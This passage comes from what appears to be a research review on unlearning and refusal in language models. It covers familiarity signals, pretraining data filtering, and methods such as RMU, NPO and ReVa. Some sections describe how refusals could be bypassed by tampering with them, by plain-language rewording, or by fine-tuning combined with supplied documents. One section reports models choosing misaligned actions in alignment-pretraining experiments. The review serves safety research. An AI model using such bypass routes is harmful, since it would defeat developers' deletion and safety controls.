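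A push this large may affect refusals in ways that ordinary activity never does. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* by re-examining Ferrando and colleagues' patterns in the smaller Gemma 2 model. Adding the "unknown" pattern at roughly the original strength raised refusals about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the pattern, only at the name, to a value near the top of its natural range, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting it there to a value far outside that range raised refusals by 12 points.

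Che and Li also copied the pattern's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. They measured how much of the natural difference in refusals came with it:

ρ = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Y is the average refusal rate, c₀ and c₁ are the questions about known and unknown entities, and Z₀ and Z₁ are the values the pattern naturally takes on those questions. If the pattern alone controlled refusal, ρ would be 1. It was 0.12 for the "unknown" pattern and 0.05 for the "known" pattern, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

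A broader familiarity signal, calculated from the average difference in activity between known and unknown entities, did better. Copying it from unknown entities to known ones carried 89% of the difference in Llama 3.1 8B and 27% in Gemma. Copying it from known entities to unknown ones removed only 7% of the difference in Llama but 61% in Gemma. Llama's results would make sense if familiarity reached the refusal by several routes, so that triggering one could cause a refusal but blocking one wouldn't prevent it. Familiarity does seem to influence refusals, but a developer who wants a model to forget Hsiao Yun-Hwa can't assume there is a single pattern to switch off.

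### Unfamiliar names that still get answers

A familiarity signal leads to refusals only if the model uses it, and many models don't seem to. In Brzezinka's tests, the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers without refusing, although the probes could tell real from invented entities in all of them. Gemma-4-12B refused 44% of questions about real entities and 62% of questions about invented ones. It refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but 3% of those about real cities, which Brzezinka attributes to a general caution about biographies.

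Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, examined this gap in the smaller Gemma 2 model. They mixed questions about real places with questions about invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the invented entities from the real ones perfectly, yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented ones. The perfect score is less impressive because many of the names looked made up. The model's initial representation of the name, before any further processing, was enough to classify 83% of them correctly. But one attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones, which spelling alone would not easily explain.

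Galeone and colleagues compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that promotes words such as "cannot". In four models, the angle between them was 78 to 83 degrees, close to a right angle, so a change along the first has little direct effect on the second. They accept that the angle can't predict whether a model will refuse, although it seems to explain why detection doesn't lead to refusal. One of the four, Llama 3.2 1B, refused every question about invented entities despite having a similar angle. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular anyway.

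They also tried to close the gap by turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and adding the result to the model's activity. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, while the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The increase may not be due to the turn. The researchers did not test the original detection direction on these questions, and in an earlier comparison with 20 invented entities, it led to 85% refusals, compared with 90% for the turned direction.

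Models can also detect that a question is impossible and answer it anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. The models often answered these questions as if they were valid. Yet in eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, a single direction in the model's activity separated impossible maths and programming questions from possible ones, with an average score of 0.939. This signal can affect the answer. In the clearest cases, pushing the activity along this direction changed whether a model treated a question as invalid 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a random push did.

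That direction was almost perpendicular to the one behind safety refusals, with an average cosine of 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Du and Hu measured this after removing the patterns of activity that answerable questions share. Without that step, the average was 0.24 and one case reached 0.78, so the two directions are less separate than they appear from the main figure. An impossible question also differs from one about an unfamiliar person. When the answer was merely missing from a passage the model had been given, pushing along the corresponding direction had a much weaker effect.

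All this predicts that refusals will match a model's ignorance only roughly. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured the match in 16 models on five sets of questions. Their *Refusal Index* is

RI = corr( rank(r_i), rank(w_i) )

where r_i is the probability that the model refuses question i and w_i is the probability that it would get the question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. To estimate the index, the researchers first let a model refuse, then made it answer the questions it had refused.

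On questions about Wikipedia facts, the five models with detailed results averaged 0.48 on the index. The average fell to 0.32 in a test where half the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, and to 0.24 where the passage contradicted itself. More accurate models were not reliably better at choosing what to refuse, since accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the index. Instructions to be more cautious made models refuse more often but hardly changed the index. A developer who relies on such instructions to make a model refuse questions about forgotten authors will therefore probably lose some correct answers about other authors too. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

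### Do knowledge and safety refusals share a mechanism?

If a knowledge refusal uses the same mechanism as a safety refusal, an attack that disables one may also disable the other. To compare the two, Son and colleagues started with their matched pairs of requests, one that a model can't answer and one that it shouldn't, and added an answerable version of each request. They kept the 213 sets of four in which all six of their models refused both original requests and answered both added ones.

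For each kind of refusal, they calculated the average change in activity between the answerable version and the refused one:

d_K = mean( h_KR − h_KC ) and d_S = mean( h_SR − h_SC )

Here h is the activity at the end of the request, K and S stand for knowledge and safety, and R and C mark the refused request and its answerable control. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. Adding either direction to the activity generally made the models refuse requests they would otherwise have answered, but the effect was much larger in some models than in others.

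This seems to conflict with Du and Hu, who found that the signal for an impossible question was almost perpendicular to the direction for safety refusals, but the two studies measured different things. Du and Hu compared impossible questions with possible ones whether or not the model refused, and the models rarely used the language of refusal. Son and colleagues included only requests that the models refused, so both of their directions contain the decision to refuse. Together, the results suggest that a model can have a separate signal that something is wrong with a question, but that when it does refuse, it uses many of the same internal mechanisms whatever the reason.

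The overlap was also lopsided. A classifier trained on the model's activity to recognise safety refusals was correct on 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases. One trained on knowledge refusals was correct on only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared part, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the model can answer. A simpler explanation is that many of the unanswerable requests concern fictional people or things, so a classifier could do well on them just by detecting unfamiliar names, which would not help with safety requests. That would also explain why classifiers for knowledge refusals were more accurate on their own kind of case (95% to 96%) than classifiers for safety refusals were on theirs (82% to 86%).

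Son and colleagues describe refusal as *commit-then-specify*, meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason in its last layers. When they decoded the activity in those layers, knowledge refusals tended towards words such as "presently" and safety refusals towards "illegal" and "privacy". This order is only approximate, since the uneven transfer between the two kinds of refusal already appeared in early layers.

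Safety refusals and knowledge refusals share so much that a technique that disables the first could also disable the second. Lim and colleagues found that tampering with one weakened the other. An attacker who disabled knowledge refusals this way would get the real profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father if it is still in the weights, and an invented one otherwise.

### A familiar name with missing facts

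Suppose the developer has erased everything in Hsiao Yun-Hwa's profile, but the name is still familiar to the model. This could happen if other documents in the retain set mention the author, or if the erasure acted only on the answers to questions. Many erasure methods also train on questions that contain the name, which might keep it familiar. However, none of the studies of familiarity described here tested a model after unlearning.

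A user now asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. The name activates the features for known entities, and they inhibit the default refusal. The model is then set to answer but has no answer to give, so it produces something plausible, such as "dentist". A default refusal that depends on familiarity makes these predictions:

| Is the name familiar? | Is the profession in the weights? | Predicted reply |
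|---|---|---|
| No | No | "I don't know", which is true |
| No | Yes | "I don't know", which is false |
| Yes | No | An invented profession |
| Yes | Yes | The real profession |

The third case occurs in practice without any unlearning. Anthropic reports that Claude can confabulate when it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Features for known entities were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Without any intervention, the model also declined when asked for a paper by a less well-known researcher.

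Ferrando and colleagues produced something like the second case when they made a model refuse a question about a famous basketball player without removing any facts from its weights. An erasure method could have the same effect by accident if it made a name unfamiliar but left the facts about the person intact. The model would then decline ordinary questions about the author, and a developer could mistake this for successful forgetting. A forced-choice test or a relearning test might still elicit the author's profession.

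If the developer wants the model to forget the whole person, erasing the facts and the familiarity together would avoid both problems. This doesn't suit a request to forget only the father's profession, because the name has to stay familiar, and a familiar name doesn't indicate that this one fact is missing. The model would need something closer to the slower judgment Glucksberg and McCloskey described, in which a person finds relevant facts and then works out that they don't answer the question. The moderate scores on the Refusal Index suggest that models can do this to some extent, but not dependably. Some developers therefore teach the refusal separately after erasing the answer.

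### Unfamiliar is not the same as forbidden

Even when default refusal works perfectly, the model treats a subject that the developer has forbidden the same way as one it never learned. This can be an advantage for a private person, because the model gives the same true reply about millions of other people, so the reply alone doesn't reveal that anyone asked for a deletion.

A model that declines only because it lacks information no longer has a reason to decline once the information comes from somewhere else. A user might paste a newspaper profile of the author into the conversation and ask about the father, or supply a laboratory protocol that the developer had removed from the training data. Withholding help with the protocol requires a safety refusal, which the model can give only if it recognises the subject.

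Web search makes this worse, because looking something up is a sensible response to not knowing it. Brzezinka proposes using a familiarity probe to send questions about unfamiliar entities to a retrieval system before the model writes anything. This would reduce confabulation for most questions, but it would also trigger a search for information the model had been made to forget.

Subjects without names are a further difficulty. The familiarity experiments used people, places, films and songs, whose names a model either has or hasn't seen often. A question about growing a dangerous virus may consist entirely of common words, such as "cell", "culture" and "temperature", that the model has often read in harmless texts. Those words could keep the default refusal switched off even if the model had forgotten every dangerous detail, and it might then invent the missing steps.

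## Models that were never taught the topic

A developer can also keep a subject out of a model by removing text about it before training. The result is much like the retrained baseline, except that a filter always misses some text. Such a model has little knowledge of the subject, so it gives the cleanest test of whether refusal depends on that knowledge. If the model can learn to decline questions about the subject while still answering others, refusal doesn't require knowing the answers.

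### Teaching the bad material first

The model may plausibly do badly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that filtering seems less effective than teaching a model the dangerous material and then teaching it how to respond. The paper credits the idea to Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a short blog post about racist text.

Wu imagines a developer who removes racist documents from the training data. A user can still ask for an essay defending a racist claim, and the model may be able to write one by generalising from other essays. Wu would rather keep the documents and then fine-tune the model to argue against such claims. The post compares this to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it instead of sheltering the child from it. Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because a better model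 can infer what a racist essay needs without having seen one.

The post offers intuitions and no experiments, and Wu calls the analogy very imperfect. Wu also asks for more than a refusal. A model has to understand a racist claim to argue against it, but it can decline a question about anthrax just by recognising the type of question. A model can also write a racist essay from ordinary words and common attitudes, whereas a laboratory protocol depends on facts that it is unlikely to guess. Wu's argument could therefore hold for racism but not for technical knowledge.

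### Language models without medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights from scratch on educational web pages. They filtered out medical text rather than text about weapons, because models this small know too little about weapons for the loss to be measurable. They kept biology to see whether the filter also reduced the models' knowledge of a neighbouring subject.

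They compared three filters, each of which relied on a classifier to find medical text:

- *Document filtering* drops every page that the classifier labels as medical.
- *Loss masking* keeps the page but doesn't train the model to predict the medical words on it. The model still reads those words as context for the rest.
- *Token removal* also replaces the medical words with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read them either.

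The document filter dropped the 18% of pages that its classifier labelled as medical. But about 77% of pages contained medical words, so more than half of all pages had some and stayed in. About half the words on the dropped pages were not medical, so the filter also removed harmless text.

To measure how much medicine the models had missed, Rathi and Radford compared amounts of computation. In slightly rearranged form, their measure is

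S = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the computation that went into the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, S was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. It grew with the size of the model. This seems to contradict Wu's prediction, but the largest model here is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

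On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on most other subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When answering health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were right at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

The researchers also tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they included a model that had learned medicine and then undergone RMU, which scrambles activity on the unwanted subject. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to reach that level, while the loss masking model needed three times as much and the document filtering model 1.5 times as much. The RMU model began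 with far worse predictions than the filtered models but improved steeply within a few steps, as one would expect if it had kept most of its knowledge.

Filtering has to happen during training, so it can't help with a deletion request that arrives afterwards. Starting late also weakens it, and loss masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training.

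### Ignorance alone did not produce refusals

After ordinary chat training, the filtered models gave made-up answers to medical questions instead of declining them. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly mentioned contaminated food. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with token removal described a process of cell division.

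Another question was how to tell a cold from Covid. All three filtered models wrote about temperature, and one defined a cold as "a lack of heat". Their training data included plenty of text about cold weather, so the word was familiar even though this meaning was not. A default refusal that depends on unfamiliar words would be unreliable on such a question. Removing the subject from the training data did not produce good replies by itself, though chat training that rewarded admitting ignorance might have improved them.

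### Teaching the refusal

Rathi and Radford first checked whether the filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. They trained a probe on each model's activations to label individual tokens as medical or not. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

The probe learned what counts as medical from about two million labelled tokens. The filtered models only had to represent medical and other words differently enough for the probe to separate them, so the probe's success doesn't mean that the models had a concept of medicine.

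They then taught the largest models to refuse. Some training examples paired one-sentence refusals with questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that people often type into search engines. The rest paired normal answers with general requests from Alpaca, after the researchers had removed the medical requests. They tested the models on new questions from both sets and repeated the training with three random seeds.

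The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering did poorly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

This is the best direct evidence that a model can learn to refuse a subject it knows almost nothing about. The model got its information about the topic from the refusal examples, which contained health questions without answers, and such questions are enough for a refusal gate.

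The evidence for an advantage over the unfiltered model is weaker. If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the health questions, even after training designed to make it refuse them. That is a low rate for a model that knows the subject, and longer or better refusal training might have closed the gap. The experiment shows that the filtered model learned the refusal more easily under one training recipe, but not that ignorance makes refusals more reliable in general.

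The evidence that document filtering fails is also uncertain. In a second version of the experiment, the models refused by producing a single special token instead of a sentence. Token removal again did much better than no filtering, but the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. It could evidently tell the two kinds of question apart, so in the first version it may have had more trouble learning to write refusals than recognising medicine.

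### Words the model never learned

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model can learn to refuse easily because it only has to distinguish tokens that appeared in its training data from tokens that didn't, which doesn't require understanding what medicine is. The internal representation of a word that the model has hardly ever processed should differ from those of ordinary words, and refusal training can teach the model to refuse in response to that difference.

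The ranking of the filters fits this account fairly well. Token removal hides medical words from the model completely and led to the most refusals. Loss masking gave no advantage, and it lets the model read the words, which makes them less unfamiliar. Document filtering leaves medical words on more than half of all pages, so the model partly learns them.

The account can't be true of every word, though. The model with token removal wrote about blood pressure and blood flow when asked about arterial clots, so its training data must have included some medical vocabulary. The classifier made mistakes, and the researchers deliberately kept text on public health, psychiatry and pregnancy. The tokenizer also splits many medical terms into fragments that occur in other words. The difference is probably one of degree, as with the familiarity signals for people and places.

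Rathi and Radford tested this idea by training probes on the models' representations to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. If filtered models merely represent all medical words as unfamiliar, their representations of the two fields should be similar. Probes on token-filtered models were indeed substantially worse at separating the fields than probes on unfiltered models, though both could distinguish either field from non-medical text. Document-filtered models had been trained on more medical words, and probes on them did about as well as probes on unfiltered models.

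The researchers ran this test only on models with 61 million weights. Small filtered models were also worse at separating medicine from everything else, but that gap was narrower in larger models, so the gap in this test might be too. If it isn't, a developer who removes several subjects can teach the model to refuse all of them, but will struggle to make it treat them differently. For example, the model might be unable to give one reply to questions about nerve agents and another to questions about viruses.

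The model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks unfamiliar, rather than medicine specifically. Both rules would give the same results on Alpaca, which consists mostly of everyday requests. Questions about other subjects that are rare in the training data, such as an obscure language or a forgotten card game, would distinguish them. A model that refused those as well would be safe but annoying, and its refusals would be weak evidence of what the developer had removed.

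The same doubt applies when the topic is a single person. A model that never read about Hsiao Yun-Hwa would have to distinguish this author from other authors it doesn't know, which is more like separating neurology from infectious disease than medicine from cooking. Refusal training could teach it the name, but the model would then be relying on the memorized name rather than on the gap in its training.

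### When exposure to bad text helped

Several studies have found the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found. Most concern *toxic* text, meaning insults, threats and similar abuse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering toxic text from training data made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most of the subjects tested.

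Li and colleagues went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25%. They expected the extra examples to give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, and measured this idea in a toy model with

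E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction in the model's activity that represents feature i, scaled to length 1, and the maximum runs over all other features j. A value near 1 means some other feature has almost the same direction, so changing one also changes the other. The value for a rare feature fell sharply as the toy model saw more examples of it.

In the language models, probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate after training on 4chan. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more of the attention heads became very good at the task. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They scored the text that the models wrote on a scale from 0 to 100:

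| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean training data | 10% toxic training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak push on internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong push on internal activity | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. The weak push is the most convincing case because it did little damage to either model's predictions of ordinary text, and about the same amount to both. The strong push did more damage to the model trained on toxic data. When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, the pushes became less effective again.

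The models with toxic data were also trained on more text in total, which weakens the comparison. Moderate amounts of 4chan improved their general knowledge scores, so some of the benefit could come from extra or more varied text. An equal amount of harmless forum posts would have been a useful control. Li and colleagues also report that, under a strong push, attacks designed to produce harmful replies succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model with toxic data and 46% on the clean one. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance.

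*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), it found that filtering out harmful text sometimes left models easier to attack with clever prompts, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the same models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and a series of examples in the prompt could still make the filtered models give harmful replies.

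Training data contain many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on different versions of the data. They filtered text about AI out of some versions, and in others they kept it and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what the developers or users intended.

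The table gives the share of misaligned choices, first after the initial training and then after chat and safety training, when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Text about AI in the training data | After initial training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 21% |
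| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Adding stories of bad behaviour throughout training made the model behave worse at first, but after safety training it behaved better than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes the behaviour easier to target later, the same explanation Li and colleagues gave for toxicity. Yet similar stories did lasting harm when they were added just before safety training. So exposure does not always help, and nobody has explained why the timing matters so much. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

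Examples of good behaviour helped most. These documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they also expose the model to the bad option. That is close to what Wu recommended. But the unfiltered text wasn't necessary. When the researchers filtered the natural text about AI and added the good examples, misaligned choices fell to 4% after initial training and 7% after safety training.

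### A missing subject or a misused word

Rathi and Radford think that their results and the toxicity results are compatible. A filter for toxic text removes insults, but the model still learns the same words from harmless sentences, so nothing about an insult looks unfamiliar. A filter for medicine removes many of the words entirely, and a word missing from the training data is easier to detect than a familiar word in a hostile sentence.

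O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from *propensities*, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. A model can be rude or try to comply with a harmful request without precise information, but it needs such information to explain how a virus becomes transmissible. That information comes from a small share of the training documents, which a filter can remove.

O'Brien and colleagues explain why filtering can keep facts out of a model but can't keep out rudeness. To refuse a topic it was never taught, a model must still be able to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover that ability, which Rathi and Radford try to explain.

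Both are plausible, but the studies differ in other ways that could account for the conflict. Li and colleagues added whole forum posts, while Tice and colleagues removed whole documents. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents, their model also became worse at refusing selectively, at least when it had to refuse in sentences. Only the model trained with token removal clearly beat the unfiltered one. Part of the contrast may therefore depend on how finely the filter works rather than whether the subject is medicine or abuse. Testing token removal on toxic text, followed by the same refusal training, would help separate the two explanations.

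The studies also measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues scored how toxic a model's writing was, and Tice and colleagues counted choices between two actions. Neither group tested whether a model would decline a topic. Exposure could help a model keep every sentence polite but be unnecessary for declining, which requires one decision at the start.

If Rathi and Radford are right, filtering followed by refusal training should work best for subjects with their own vocabulary. It should work better for medicine than for fraud, because a request for an email that tricks somebody into revealing a password uses only common words. One could test this by comparing refusal rates for the existing health questions that contain technical terms, such as "diabetic retinopathy", with rates for those that don't, such as the one about colds. A much higher rate for the technical questions would support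 the explanation, and would also suggest that attackers could avoid refusals more easily by using plain language.

### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest test of filtering for dangerous knowledge, training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. To find text related to biological weapons, they used a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 biology papers. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

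The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. On the standard version of this test, random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

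In the relearning test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a trained model's activity on harmful text, because the knowledge was still in the model. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores at all, since they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

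The filtered models could still learn the topic through fine-tuning, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing time, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

They also tried adding false documents about dangerous biology to reduce the models' knowledge further. This gave no clear benefit, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess. This may matter for refusals, because refusal training also exposes a model to the vocabulary of the missing subject. Rathi and Radford did not test whether their models relearned medicine faster after learning to refuse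 it, and future work should test this.

A blog post about EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project argues that a model that doesn't know how to build a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses. This is a fair point about a model working alone, apart from the danger of confabulation.

The argument fails when the information comes from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, had another model write a question about each, and asked the questions with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model, because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, even when combined with filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

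These models had no chat training, so the study doesn't measure refusals. Rathi and Radford's models did learn to refuse, but their test questions came without any supporting text, so it is unclear whether a model whose refusals depend on unfamiliar words would still refuse when given a helpful passage. A passage full of technical terms might trigger the refusal more strongly, while a plain-language explanation of the same procedure might not trigger it at all. Repeating the refusal test with both kinds of passage would take little compute because it needs no new training.

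## Erasing the answer and teaching the refusal

A developer who receives a deletion request after training has to change the existing model. If the developer only erases the answer, the model tends to confabulate. Refusal training alone tends to leave the answer in the weights, so several groups have tried to combine the two methods.

### Two ways to erase an answer

Many of these attempts build on one of two methods, RMU and NPO. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's internal activity. The developer picks a layer and a random direction, then trains the model so that its activity at that layer moves to one fixed point whenever it reads text from the forget set:

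L_RMU = mean ‖h_t − c·u‖²

Here h_t is the activity at token t, u is the random direction and c sets how far the fixed point lies along u. The mean covers all tokens in the forget set. A separate term penalises changes on ordinary text. After training, later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for every forbidden text, so they have little to build an answer from.

NPO (negative preference optimisation) lowers the probability of the answer:

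L_NPO = (2/β) · mean log(1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β)

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the true answer y when asked question x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability in the original model. The constant β controls how quickly the pressure eases. An older method, *gradient ascent*, runs ordinary training in reverse and never stops pushing the answer down. NPO slows down as it succeeds. With β = 0.4, the push on an answer that has become 1,000 times less likely is about 12% of its initial strength. Gu and colleagues write that NPO's loss grows without limit, as it does in gradient ascent, but this is a mistake. The loss approaches zero as the answer's probability falls, and Chen and colleagues, who use nearly the same formula, derive the same slowing.

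Neither formula specifies what the model should say instead. *Distinguishable Deletion* gives examples of the resulting answers. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, an RMU model returned nothing. An NPO model replied that the author often writes "within the framework of English literature", which gives away the correct answer. Another question asked about an author's parents, a paramedic and a lawyer. A larger NPO model described a marine biologist and an artist, and the RMU model repeated the word "could".

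NPO can also damage the rest of the model much more than RMU does. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the original model answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 53 after NPO and 1,597 after RMU. They used a ready-made NPO model, and *Distinguishable Deletion* reports milder damage when the same original model was trained separately with NPO.

### A definition of honest unlearning

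Gu and colleagues call unlearning honest if the model has lost the targeted knowledge, admits this when asked, and keeps admitting it when asked again. The model must also remain as capable and honest as before on everything else. By this definition, making up an answer to replace the forgotten one is dishonest, and so is refusing a question but answering a reworded version of it.

They tested nine existing methods, mostly on an open chat model called Zephyr-7B, with hazardous biology as the subject to forget. One method trains the model to decline. Three, including RMU and a variant called BLUR, scramble its activity. The other five, including NPO and gradient ascent, lower the probability of the answers. None of the nine met the definition.

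To find out whether refusals last, the researchers put about 1,200 questions to each model. Whenever a model refused, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" It had to reply yes or no. Their two-round score is

R₂ = R₁ × C

where R₁ is the share of questions the model refuses at first and C is the share of those refusals that it stands by. A "yes" or another refusal counts as standing by it.

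This check is useful for catching refusals that are only a habit of wording, but the follow-up doesn't ask for the answer, so a model that says "no" hasn't revealed anything. "No" can also mean "no, I don't know", and a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would score well. The score therefore measures whether a model sticks to its statement, which is only loosely related to whether the knowledge is gone.

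### Adding a refusal after RMU

Training a model to say "I don't know" without erasing anything did badly on this measure. After this training, a second model, with 8 billion weights, refused 15% of the questions, and only about a third of those refusals lasted into the second round. Its score on multiple-choice questions about the same material hardly changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. The training also reduced the share of Zephyr's replies that followed a required format from 99% to 27%.

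The researchers then tried adding refusals to models that had already been through RMU or BLUR. They compared "I don't know" training with their own method, *ReVa* (refusal-vector alignment):

| Treatment of Zephyr | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds | Share of refusals that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
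| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

ReVa starts with 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield. The prompt strongly urges the model to admit ignorance. The researchers record the model's activity just before it replies and average it over the 20 questions. This average, r, replaces the random direction in RMU's formula:

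L_ReVa = mean ‖h_t − c·r‖²

RMU moves the model's internal representation of forbidden text to a meaningless point, while ReVa moves it towards the model's state just before it says it doesn't know. ReVa's further training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" training, and barely changed the general-knowledge score.

The refusals are still far from dependable. The model gave some other reply to about 39% of questions in the first round. In a longer test with reworded follow-ups, the refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. The refusals also hardly carried over to multiple-choice questions. When "I don't know" was one of five options, the model with RMU and ReVa chose it 3% to 7% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 3% for the original model.

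The same model scored 30.6% on the four-option biology test, where guessing gives 25%. Some knowledge may have survived, or the model may have favoured the longest option, which O'Brien and colleagues found to be right unusually often. *Distinguishable Deletion* reports 25.6% for RMU alone on the same model, so ReVa may have restored a little of what RMU had suppressed, although the two figures come from different training runs.

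### What the model still has to recognise

RMU and ReVa both require the model to respond differently to hazardous biology and to ordinary text. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would scramble its activity on everything or on nothing. The layers up to the target layer must therefore hold enough information to identify the topic. In principle they need no information about the answer, because the target point is the same whatever the correct answer is. But the training doesn't remove answers from the earlier layers, since it only has to stop them from getting past the target layer.

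One of Gu and colleagues' experiments suggests that the refusal uses the recognition that RMU leaves behind. When they applied ReVa directly to the original model, it refused only 2% to 3% of the questions and scored as well as before on the biology test. They call this superficial refusal, but the model hardly refused at all. More likely, RMU had already mapped the forbidden texts to one point in the model's activity, and ReVa only had to move that point. Without RMU, 150 short training steps may not have been enough to separate these texts from others.

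If this is right, RMU makes the refusal easier to learn by giving the model a clear internal sign that a text belongs to the forbidden subject, and the model refuses because of that sign rather than because it is ignorant. The refusal tests used only hazardous questions, so they don't show how precise the sign is. Measuring how often the model declines harmless biology questions would show this.

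### Separate training for forgetting and refusing

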